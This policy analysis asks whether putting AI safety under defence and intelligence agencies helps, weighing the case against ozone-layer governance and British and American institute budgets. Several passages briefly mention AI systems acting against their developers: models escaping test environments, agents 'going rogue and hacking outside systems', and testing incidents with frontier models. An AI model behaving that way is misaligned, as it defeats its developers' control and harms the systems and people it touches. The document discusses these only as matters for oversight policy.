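# Does national-security ownership help AI safety? Resources and authority compared with ozone policy

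## The claim and the terms it uses

National-security ownership of AI risk means that defence, intelligence or security officials make the decisions about reducing harm from artificial intelligence, control the budget for that work, or oversee the people who do it. Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023 and placed them in civilian departments. Since then, officials in both countries have increasingly described AI risk as a matter of national security, and in the United States security officials have taken over some of the decisions. People disagree about whether this change helps make AI safer.

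Ozone policy stayed under civil control. Diplomats negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which, as amended, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and environment agencies put it into effect. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced that a new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would coordinate the federal government's AI efforts. AFP reported in *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies and has no background in the technology industry. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job now includes leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

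Most of the evidence on the dispute comes from three offices, two of which have new names. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

- AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for the British government, in some cases before their public release.
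- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), now has "Super Intelligence" in its title and the initials CAISSI.
- CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, supplies AI tools to the armed forces and took the name Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

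### Securitization

Securitization is the term in international relations for turning an issue into a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde defined it in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Somebody presents an issue as an urgent threat to the survival of something valued and persuades an audience to accept exceptional measures against it. The thing under threat, called the "referent object", is usually the state, though later writers have extended the term to individuals and humanity as a whole.

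*WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* points out that the 1998 book describes securitization in two stages, in which an actor makes the argument and a significant audience then comes to accept it. A minister who calls AI an existential threat but convinces nobody has only attempted to securitize it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a securitized issue need not truly endanger a state's survival; it only has to be persuasively portrayed as doing so.

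Scholars disagree about whether securitization requires exceptional measures. For Buzan and his co-authors, a full securitization included emergency action and breaking free of ordinary rules. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, reports that other scholars object because leaders in liberal democracies who make a security claim do not always follow it with exceptional policies. American AI policy in 2026 gives this objection some support. In June Trump signed an order on innovation and security in advanced AI, but Austin and Barsky (2026) note in a client alert for the law firm Holland & Knight that the government review of frontier models it set up is voluntary. A government can therefore treat AI as a security issue without gaining the power to compel that supporters of the security label hope for.

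Security language also takes more than one form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press. In the government texts they found both threat-based and risk-based language. Threat-based language names an adversary, presses for urgent action and justifies secrecy. Risk-based language looks for conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precaution within ordinary regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly risk-based. "Risk" and "regulation" were its most prominent codes, at 42 and 20 per cent, even though the order treated national security as one of the things at stake. The researchers conclude that managing risks works better in the long run than identifying threats, and that it makes cooperation easier. This conclusion rests more on argument than on the coding, because the data show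 how officials talk but not what a department then did with its money or staff.

In debates about AI policy, "securitisation" often has another meaning. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, uses it for the movement of AI capabilities, or of decisions about them, from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security apparatus. Leicht treats this as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production somewhere in the middle and consumer electronics at the other. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe how people come to accept a claim, while Leicht describes who decides, and a government can change one without changing the other.

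### Framing, ownership and use

Three arrangements therefore need separate names.

**Security framing** means describing AI risk in terms of national security, whichever body is in charge. For example, the British government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but kept it in the civil department responsible for science and technology.

**National-security ownership** means that defence, intelligence or security officials are in charge of the decisions, the budget or the reporting line. For example, Section 3 of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the work on secure release of frontier models to the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency.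 These three must consult others, including the Commerce Department, acting through the standards institute that houses CAISI. Austin and Barsky read the order as raising the NSA and the Treasury to central oversight roles. Because the Treasury is a civil department, this is shared ownership, and most real cases are likely to be similarly mixed.

**Use of security resources by a civil body** means that the civil body stays in charge and draws on security agencies' people, facilities or secrets. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The civil institute chaired the taskforce, and defence, energy and homeland-security officials sat on it.

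People who argue for ownership can easily cite evidence that supports one of the other arrangements instead. If a weapons scientist with a clearance helps CAISI find a dangerous capability in a model, that shows the scientist was useful, but it gives no reason to move CAISI into the Pentagon. Likewise, a parliament that votes more money for an institute with "security" in its name has responded to how the institute is described rather than to who owns it.

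The arrangements may not stay separate for long, though. Leicht worries that framing will turn into ownership because people come to expect it. In this account, prominent people predict that the security agencies will take over AI, other organizations rewrite their proposals to suit the coming regime, and the rewriting helps bring it about. Leicht argues from the incentives of those involved and does not trace an institution through the whole sequence. In early 2025, Leicht still saw little sign that the American government was moving in that direction. The June 2026 order and Clayton's appointment have since made that observation out of date, but neither shows that the framing caused the change.

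### The case for security ownership, and the reply

Laid out as premises, the case in favour is this:

1. Reducing risk from AI takes money, experts with security clearances, access to developers' models, and power to compel.
2. National-security ownership supplies these four things.
3. Civil ownership would not supply them, or would supply too little.
4. Security officials will spend them on risk reduction.

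If all four hold, national-security ownership helps AI safety. They are claims of different kinds, however, and they can fail separately.

Premise 1 is probably the easiest to accept, but the need it describes varies with the hazard. Testing whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret, while testing whether a model tries to avoid being switched off mostly requires the model and time to study it.

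Premise 2 makes four separate factual claims. For example, security ownership might bring clearances immediately but no new money. People may also expect money from any kind of political closeness. After CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, some people argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to the Associated Press. This was a hope, and it concerned the White House, which is not a security agency.

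Without premise 3, the argument shows only that security officials could do the job. Much of the support for premise 3 is political. Leicht suspects that some safety advocates favour a security approach because Republicans are reluctant to regulate a commercial technology but might be more willing to make a strategic one reliable. This is a guess about motives, but the argument it describes is serious, because a civil regulator can't protect anyone if Congress will never create it.

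Premise 4 depends on what counts as risk reduction. Here the term means lowering the chance or scale of harm from AI, whoever causes it, including harm from one's own government and harm that nobody intended. A memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 aimed to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and intelligence agencies and to protect the systems from foreign theft and manipulation, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Protection from theft may well reduce harm, since a thief could misuse the model. Faster military use might reduce harm or add to it, depending on how well the systems work. If premise 4 is false, the first three premises don't support the case, because an agency with the wrong priorities can do more damage if it has ample funding and legal force.

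Critics reply that the agencies with the money, clearances and legal authority exist to win contests with rival states, and will put winning before reducing risk whenever the two conflict. They can cite Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and CDAO chief Cameron Stanley's description of his office's mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain".

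### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm people deliberately cause with a model, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making weapons. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Many safety researchers worry about both, but the two need different remedies, and different bodies are best placed to apply them.

This roughly matches an older distinction in English between "security" and "safety". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which appeared in the week AISI was renamed, uses "security" where people fear an attacker and "safety" where the thing itself may be faulty, as in aviation. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The Center, an American advocacy group, objected that AISI's new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child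 sexual abuse. When a model running part of an electricity grid malfunctions, there is no perpetrator. The Center compared attending only to misuse with ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The comparison is a good one, but the Center was judging an announcement a few days old, and an institute's later research may be broader than the remit in its press release.

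The concern is stronger for bodies that governments built to deal with enemies and criminals. These bodies collect intelligence on hostile actors, deter and prosecute them, and keep secrets from them. The US Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November 2026. Its founding memorandum, as quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is directed against misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. All of these are possible defendants or adversaries. When a model breaks out of its test environment because of an accident in its training, there is no adversary, and there is no defendant unless prosecutors can show that the developer broke a law.

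Some security skills do carry over to AI safety. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network looks much like a human intruder to the people defending it, so network monitoring and containment help against both. AFP's report on Clayton's appointment mentioned recent cases of AI systems "going rogue and hacking outside systems". But it is not obvious how deterrence or prosecution would work on a model. Secrecy may even do harm, because it hides flaws from outside researchers who might have found them, as well as from adversaries.

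Security officials do not always confine themselves to misuse. Under Clayton's chairmanship, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a risk study that covers "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. The force gave the study to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a civil advisory body, so it is little evidence of how an intelligence or defence agency would handle loss of control with its own staff. Premises 2 and 4 of the case in favour therefore each need testing twice, because security ownership could do a great deal against foreign hackers and almost nothing about a model that its own developers cannot control.

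### The standard of comparison

A fair test compares national-security ownership with a civil body that has the legal power to demand information and set binding rules, and enough money to hire people who can check what companies tell it. Comparing it with no policy at all would be unfair because almost any competent agency would look useful.

Such bodies are ordinary. The Associated Press cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI is a poor stand-in for such a body in this comparison because in November 2026 it was a tiny office without a permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. If a defence agency outperforms it, the difference may be due entirely to money and leadership rather than to the security mission.

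Supporters of security ownership can object that this standard compares a real agency with an imaginary one. The objection has some weight, but answering it requires separating the question of whether a properly equipped civil body could do the work from the question of whether lawmakers would ever equip one. Ozone policy is evidence mainly on the first question, because its civil bodies had legal authority and funding. The second is a political judgement about particular legislatures, and it applies to security agencies too. If Congress is unwilling to pass any law that binds AI developers, assigning AI safety to the Pentagon or the NSA will not create one, and supporters then have to show that those agencies already have a suitable power.

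## What money, expertise and legal force ozone policy had

Critics of security ownership can argue that ozone policy never needed the money, experts, access and compulsion that security agencies offer. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators and used them to clean electronics. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys ozone. The Ozone Secretariat, the small United Nations office that serves the Montreal Protocol, says that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The critics' claim could mean that ozone policy did without these resources and powers, that it got them from civil bodies, or that the problem was easy enough to need little of them.

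### Money

The treaty started with almost no money of its own. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, a revised budget for 1990, provided $270,000 for consultants and $97,000 for a lawyer, a scientist and an administrator, whom the treaty shared with the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The lawyer and the administrator did not arrive until early 1991, according to the Secretariat's notes on a later budget, and the scientist was due that July, nearly four years after governments signed the treaty.

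The office is still small. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025) lists seventeen posts, eight of them in support grades, and a budget of $6,047,195 for 2025. The Secretariat asked for a second scientist because one official had been doing most of the scientific and technical work, which it considered unsustainable. Governments then approved $5,912,612 for 2026, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. This was less than either of the two options the Secretariat had offered.

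The large sums went through the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. In the first few years after 1987, most developed countries agreed to cut their use of the chemicals, but few developing countries did, according to LegiStorm's summary of congressional testimony, *Operations of the Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1997). Governments meeting in London in 1990 therefore agreed to pay these costs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* required contributions to be on top of other transfers to developing countries, so that donors could not relabel existing aid.

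The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* allowed up to $80 million more as further countries joined. At a meeting in June 1991, the parties raised the total to $200 million and welcomed China's announcement that it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. In December 1992 a British minister described a $240 million fund (Hansard, 1992). Pledges from 1991 to 2025 came to $5.14 billion, or about $147 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By then the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. Its 10,584 projects, in 144 countries, include national ozone offices and training for technicians and customs officers.

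Civilian bodies controlled this money throughout. An executive committee of the treaty's parties supervises the World Bank and the UN agencies that run the projects. Developing countries have the same voting power over the fund as industrial ones, which *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls an almost revolutionary precedent. The fund staff planned for 1991 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* were mostly economists, engineers and environmental scientists.

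Civil control has not always brought enough money, though. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their expert panel estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The Multilateral Fund's budget for the previous three years was $965 million. Part of the money now goes towards cutting hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't deplete ozone, so the gap doesn't measure how well governments fund ozone protection alone.

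### Expertise

Most of the science came from civil agencies and universities. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported the hole that opens over Antarctica each spring. According to NOAA (2017), there were still at least three competing theories about its cause when an American-led expedition flew into the hole from Punta Arenas, Chile, in 1987. NOAA is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civil science agency in the Commerce Department.

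The expedition could test the chemical explanation directly. Chlorine forms chlorine monoxide when it destroys ozone, so if chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide should be plentiful where ozone was scarce. Testing this meant measuring both gases inside the hole, at an altitude few aircraft can reach, so NASA used the ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane. *Large-scale variations in ozone and polar stratospheric clouds measured with airborne lidar* calls it an "advanced U-2" and says it came from NASA's Ames Research Center, which also supplied a DC-8, a converted airliner.

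The ER-2 research aircraft first flew south from Punta Arenas on 17 August, according to Tuck's *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017). *Temporal trends and transport within and around the Antarctic polar vortex* records that the aircraft made twelve flights into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the air over Antarctica. On 16 September its instruments measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide as ozone fell, which NOAA calls strong evidence that man-made chemicals were involved.

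The security world contributed the aircraft's design, but NASA owned the plane and led the mission. Britain's Meteorological Office, then part of the Ministry of Defence, also sent forecasters with experience of the Falkland Islands because the ER-2 was sensitive to wind. NASA's *Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* lists the office among the participants, along with the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body of the industry under suspicion.

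Security bodies do not seem to have supplied the urgency either. In *A look back at AAOE*, Murphy recalls that most of the ER-2 instrument teams had already spent almost two months in Australia that year, and that some resented a second mission at short notice. Murphy thinks Bob Watson of NASA and Art Schmeltekopf of NOAA pushed the mission through.

The evidence also came too late to influence the original treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of the decisive flight, before anyone could have analysed the data. The flights did strengthen the case for the much tighter limits that governments adopted in London in 1990.

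Regulators also needed engineers who knew which uses of the chemicals had a workable substitute. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, set up in 1990, has committees on subjects such as foams and fire suppression. Engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals have served on these committees alongside government and university specialists. Some had a commercial interest in the committees' conclusions, but they knew what would work in a factory, and governments made the decisions. The treaty does not pay panel members a salary, but for 2026 the Secretariat proposed $380,000 for travel by members and experts from developing countries.

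Hardly any of this work required a security clearance. The scientists at Punta Arenas issued a statement of their preliminary findings in their own name. *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (Gaines and Hipskind, 1989) notes that the statement did not necessarily represent the views of the organizations that paid for the mission. Scientists on a classified programme would rarely have that freedom.

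### Access to producers' data

CFC makers began sharing production figures before any treaty required it. From the 1970s, the main Western producers sent their figures to an accounting firm, which published only the totals so that no company revealed its sales to competitors.

Article 7 of the treaty later required every government to report production, imports and exports each year, which in practice meant getting the numbers from companies. Of 198 parties, 194 had reported their 2024 data by 31 October 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). The other four were Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe. The parties declared them in breach of the treaty, urged them to report and asked a committee to review their cases.

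Countries' reports can be wrong, but scientists can check them against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 NOAA researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although countries had reported almost no production, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Reported and measured emissions still differ for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties at Kigali only encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

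This access was limited. Regulators needed to know how many tonnes a company made, but they did not have to study each producer's version, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it. An evaluator of a frontier model has to examine the model itself. Outsiders also have no equivalent of atmospheric measurements for detecting a dangerous model that a developer keeps inside the company.

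### Compulsion

American regulators used binding rules early. In 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants in most spray cans. They based the ban on a theory and laboratory chemistry.

The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act had already required the EPA to regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance that it could reasonably expect to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health or welfare. This broad power covered unintended harm. But the EPA was slow to apply it to the other uses of CFCs, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make it act. In 1990 Congress wrote a phase-out into the act, which left the agency much less discretion.

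The treaty put pressure on countries as well as companies. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later rules also restricted exports to non-members. A country that stayed outside could not expect to take over the business that members were giving up. Joining also brought developing countries money from the Multilateral Fund.

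The treaty relies heavily on consent among its members. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a speaker at a 2026 working-group meeting warned that a disputed election might force the first vote in the treaty's 40-year history.

The phase-out made CFCs scarce and expensive, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought CFC-12 into the United States, largely to refill car air conditioners. The EPA, the Customs Service and the Justice Department investigated and prosecuted them, and courts sent some to prison. Customs was then part of the Treasury but has since moved to the Department of Homeland Security, so the same investigation today would involve a security department, although the work would hardly differ.

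### The Pentagon's rules on solvents and halons

The Pentagon contributed mainly by changing its own rules. Its specifications required contractors to clean circuit boards with CFC solvents, chiefly CFC-113, and many manufacturers followed the same specifications for civilian goods. A company could not switch to another cleaner and keep selling to the armed forces. In the late 1980s the EPA, the Pentagon and electronics companies tested alternatives together, and the Pentagon then rewrote its specifications to accept cleaners that worked as well as the CFC solvents.

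Halons, which put out fires but destroy ozone, were harder to replace. The armed forces relied on them in aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where a fire can kill a crew in seconds. They also released halons in training and equipment tests, and could cut back on those releases. The Pentagon later built a halon reserve for uses that had no substitute.

Congress and the EPA set the overall limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Pentagon decided how to meet them in its own purchasing. Congress also restricted that purchasing through a 1992 law, which barred new defence contracts from requiring the most damaging chemicals after June 1993 unless a senior official approved.

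The Pentagon deserves credit for all this, but its own specifications had created some of the demand for ozone-depleting chemicals that it later removed.

### Three readings of "never needed"

Ozone policy had billions of dollars, leading scientists, annual production data and the force of criminal law, so the claim that it used no such resources is false. The claim is closest to true for security clearances, because the essential chemistry was public.

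Ozone policy generally did not get these resources from security owners. Where security bodies helped, civil bodies used their resources. The ER-2 probably sped up an answer that scientists would have reached anyway, since teams on the ground in Antarctica had already found signs of unusual chlorine chemistry in 1986. The change in military specifications is a better example of help that civil bodies could not have supplied themselves, because only the Pentagon could rewrite those specifications. This required the Pentagon to cooperate, but not to run ozone policy.

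This counts against premise 3 of the case for security ownership, that civil bodies would supply too little. How much it counts is less clear, because ozone is a single case, cited because it went well. Diplomats and environment agencies have also been in charge of climate policy, with far less success. Ozone shows that civil ownership can work for a global hazard, but not how often it does.

Ozone policy needed less money, expertise and legal force partly because the problem was easier. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. No government expected better refrigerants to help it defeat a rival.

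Many substitutes were not on the market in 1987, and companies had little reason to develop them until they expected limits on CFCs, so the problem now looks easy partly because of regulation. Some uses still lack easy substitutes. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, and in 2025, nearly four decades after the treaty, the parties recorded that at least one alternative for the cargo holds of new aircraft designs "might soon be available". The relative ease of the problem explains why regulators could manage without secret knowledge or close inspection of products, but they still used a good deal of money and legal force.

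### Why AI might need more

AI differs from ozone in ways that could raise the need for all four resources. One is secrecy, since any competent laboratory could study CFCs, but only the developer may know what its newest AI model can do. Whichever department it belongs to, an AI regulator will therefore probably need closer access than ozone regulators had, and some experts with security clearances for tests that draw on state secrets.

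AI also changes faster than the chemicals the ozone treaty controls. The chemistry of CFC-12 is the same now as in 1974, so the treaty could work with three-year budgets and an expert assessment every four years. Developers replace frontier models within months. A body that reviewed them on the ozone timetable would usually be studying models that people had stopped using, so oversight of AI would need permanent technical staff and the power to act between meetings.

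Military demand is the hardest difference between ozone and AI to deal with. The Pentagon wanted clean circuit boards and did not much care whether CFC-113 cleaned them. With AI, the armed forces want the capability itself, which may also be what makes a model dangerous. Defence agencies' cooperation therefore matters more than it did for ozone, but they also have a stronger reason to resist limits if they are in charge.

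## Budgets: whether a security label brings safety more money

Legislatures vote very large sums for defence and seldom cut the total by much, while civil science agencies often have to fight for their budgets. Supporters of security ownership infer that safety work would do better as a small item in a large, protected budget. That is true only if some of the money reaches safety work after the move. Britain and the United States offer a partial test, because both governments took "safety" out of their institute's name in 2025 but only Britain replaced it with "security".

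### AISI before and after its renaming

According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. While the institute still had "safety" in its name, ministers promised to hold its yearly funding at the 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

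When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced a new team on criminal misuse but no new money. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change".

DSIT, the science department that runs AISI, put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). The new name probably had little effect on this figure, since the Treasury had set departments' totals for that year in October 2024. The first full spending round after the renaming, in June 2025, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT spread this evenly from 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year, which is 9 per cent below the 2025/26 budget even before inflation. It described the money as enough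 "to maintain current operations".

Other bodies in the same plans did better without a security label. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, rises from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion. AISI might have lost more under its old name, but DSIT's total research budget was growing faster than inflation, so the security label wasn't protecting AISI from a general cut in research funding.

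In October 2026, twenty months after the renaming, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, without specifying how many years it would cover. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

The chancellor, John Healey, presented the money as part of safeguarding national security, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That framing may well have helped him justify the increase, but there are other explanations. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to growing alarm about incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, had also asked for more AISI funding in its Budget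 submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

The same Budget gave £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, to find weaknesses in national infrastructure. AISI received more while staying in a civil department. If the security argument did bring in the money, AISI didn't have to change owners to get it.

### CAISI under three names

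CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025, so the centre's funding was the same before and after that. The change to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026 is too recent to judge.

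CAISI's $10 million is also not guaranteed. Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 spending agreement as giving "no less than" $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civil agency that houses CAISI. The agreement gives CAISI itself "up to" $10 million, so it could receive less.

Dropping "safety" from its name did not change CAISI's funding. This is little evidence of what a security label would do, because the 2025 name referred to standards and innovation, not security.

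Published comparisons with Britain differ because they count different things. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued £120 million at $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £60 million a year is about $80 million, consistent with the AP's ratio. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for CAISI by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. It also had more than three times the staff.

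The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would add $16.1 million to CAISI's budget and bring it to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) starts from a slightly higher base and gives a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, taking NIST's AI work from 93 posts to 127. It is the only programme increase in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which proposes cuts to quantum research, biotechnology and most of the agency's other work.

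This request is the best American evidence that a security argument can attract money, although officials also cited commercial rivalry, saying the money would advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million would go towards evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The evaluations could reduce risk, but it is hard to see how promoting American values in AI would, so not all of the increase would go towards safety.

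### How defence spending compares

The administration's fiscal 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion is 4,600 times CAISI's $10 million.

A closer comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau.

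| Budget | Amount | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2027 request | $27 million | 2.7 |
| AISI, 2026/27 plan | about $80 million | 8 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2027 Senate bill | $414.2 million | 41 |
| Defence AI infrastructure, 2027 request | $46 billion | 4,600 |

These figures support the claim that security work attracts money, but they aren't directly comparable because the Pentagon describes its request as large, one-time investments, while CAISI's $10 million is an annual operating budget. Civil bodies can also raise far more than CAISI, as ozone's Multilateral Fund has.

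MeriTalk's breakdown of the defence request gives no separate sum for testing or safety research, so their share is unknown. The armed forces test much of what they buy, and some of the $46 billion could pay for that. But a test of whether a system performs its mission may reveal little about whether it would act against its operators' intentions. Supporters can fairly reply that even one-tenth of one per cent of that sum would be $46 million, more than four times CAISI's budget.

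But a large defence budget does not protect every item within it. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.072 trillion for the Pentagon, essentially the amount requested, but offered the Space Force $54.8 billion instead of the requested $59.1 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is less certain than most defence money because the administration sought it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". A safety team inside the Pentagon would compete with satellites, munitions and drones for money, and would have few supporters in Congress whose districts depended on it.

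### Alignment grants from a security institute

A body with a security name can still fund work on loss of control. In July 2025, five months after its renaming, the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI puts its grant funding for research into solutions to AI risk at more than £15 million. Spending £15 million in 2025/26 alone would have used a little under a quarter of AISI's budget for that year. The yearly cost is probably much lower, because research grants usually run for more than a year and outside partners contribute to the project.

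AISI also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the fund covers protecting critical systems from failure as well as preventing misuse. The 2026 Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

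This partly answers the worry that "security" would come to mean only misuse. But AISI awards its grants from within a civil department, so they are evidence about security framing. They don't show that a defence or intelligence agency would fund alignment research with the same money.

### Whether CAISI's budget may yet rise

Supporters can reply that it is too early to judge the American case, and that CAISI's informal reporting to the White House may still bring it money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

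But the White House requested the larger budget in April, months before the new reporting arrangement became public, so CAISI evidently did not need to be closer to the president to get that request. The increase depends on a vote in Congress. In mid-November the government was still running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and such laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding level.

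The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and the other science agencies. The House version of the bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested, so expanding CAISI would probably leave less money for other laboratory work.

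Authorisation bills, by contrast, set out what an agency should do and how much Congress may later give it. Three proposals from 2026 would write CAISI into law:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.
- The Great American AI Act, still a draft when its sponsors released it in June, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
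- The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February, would also expand the government's power to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

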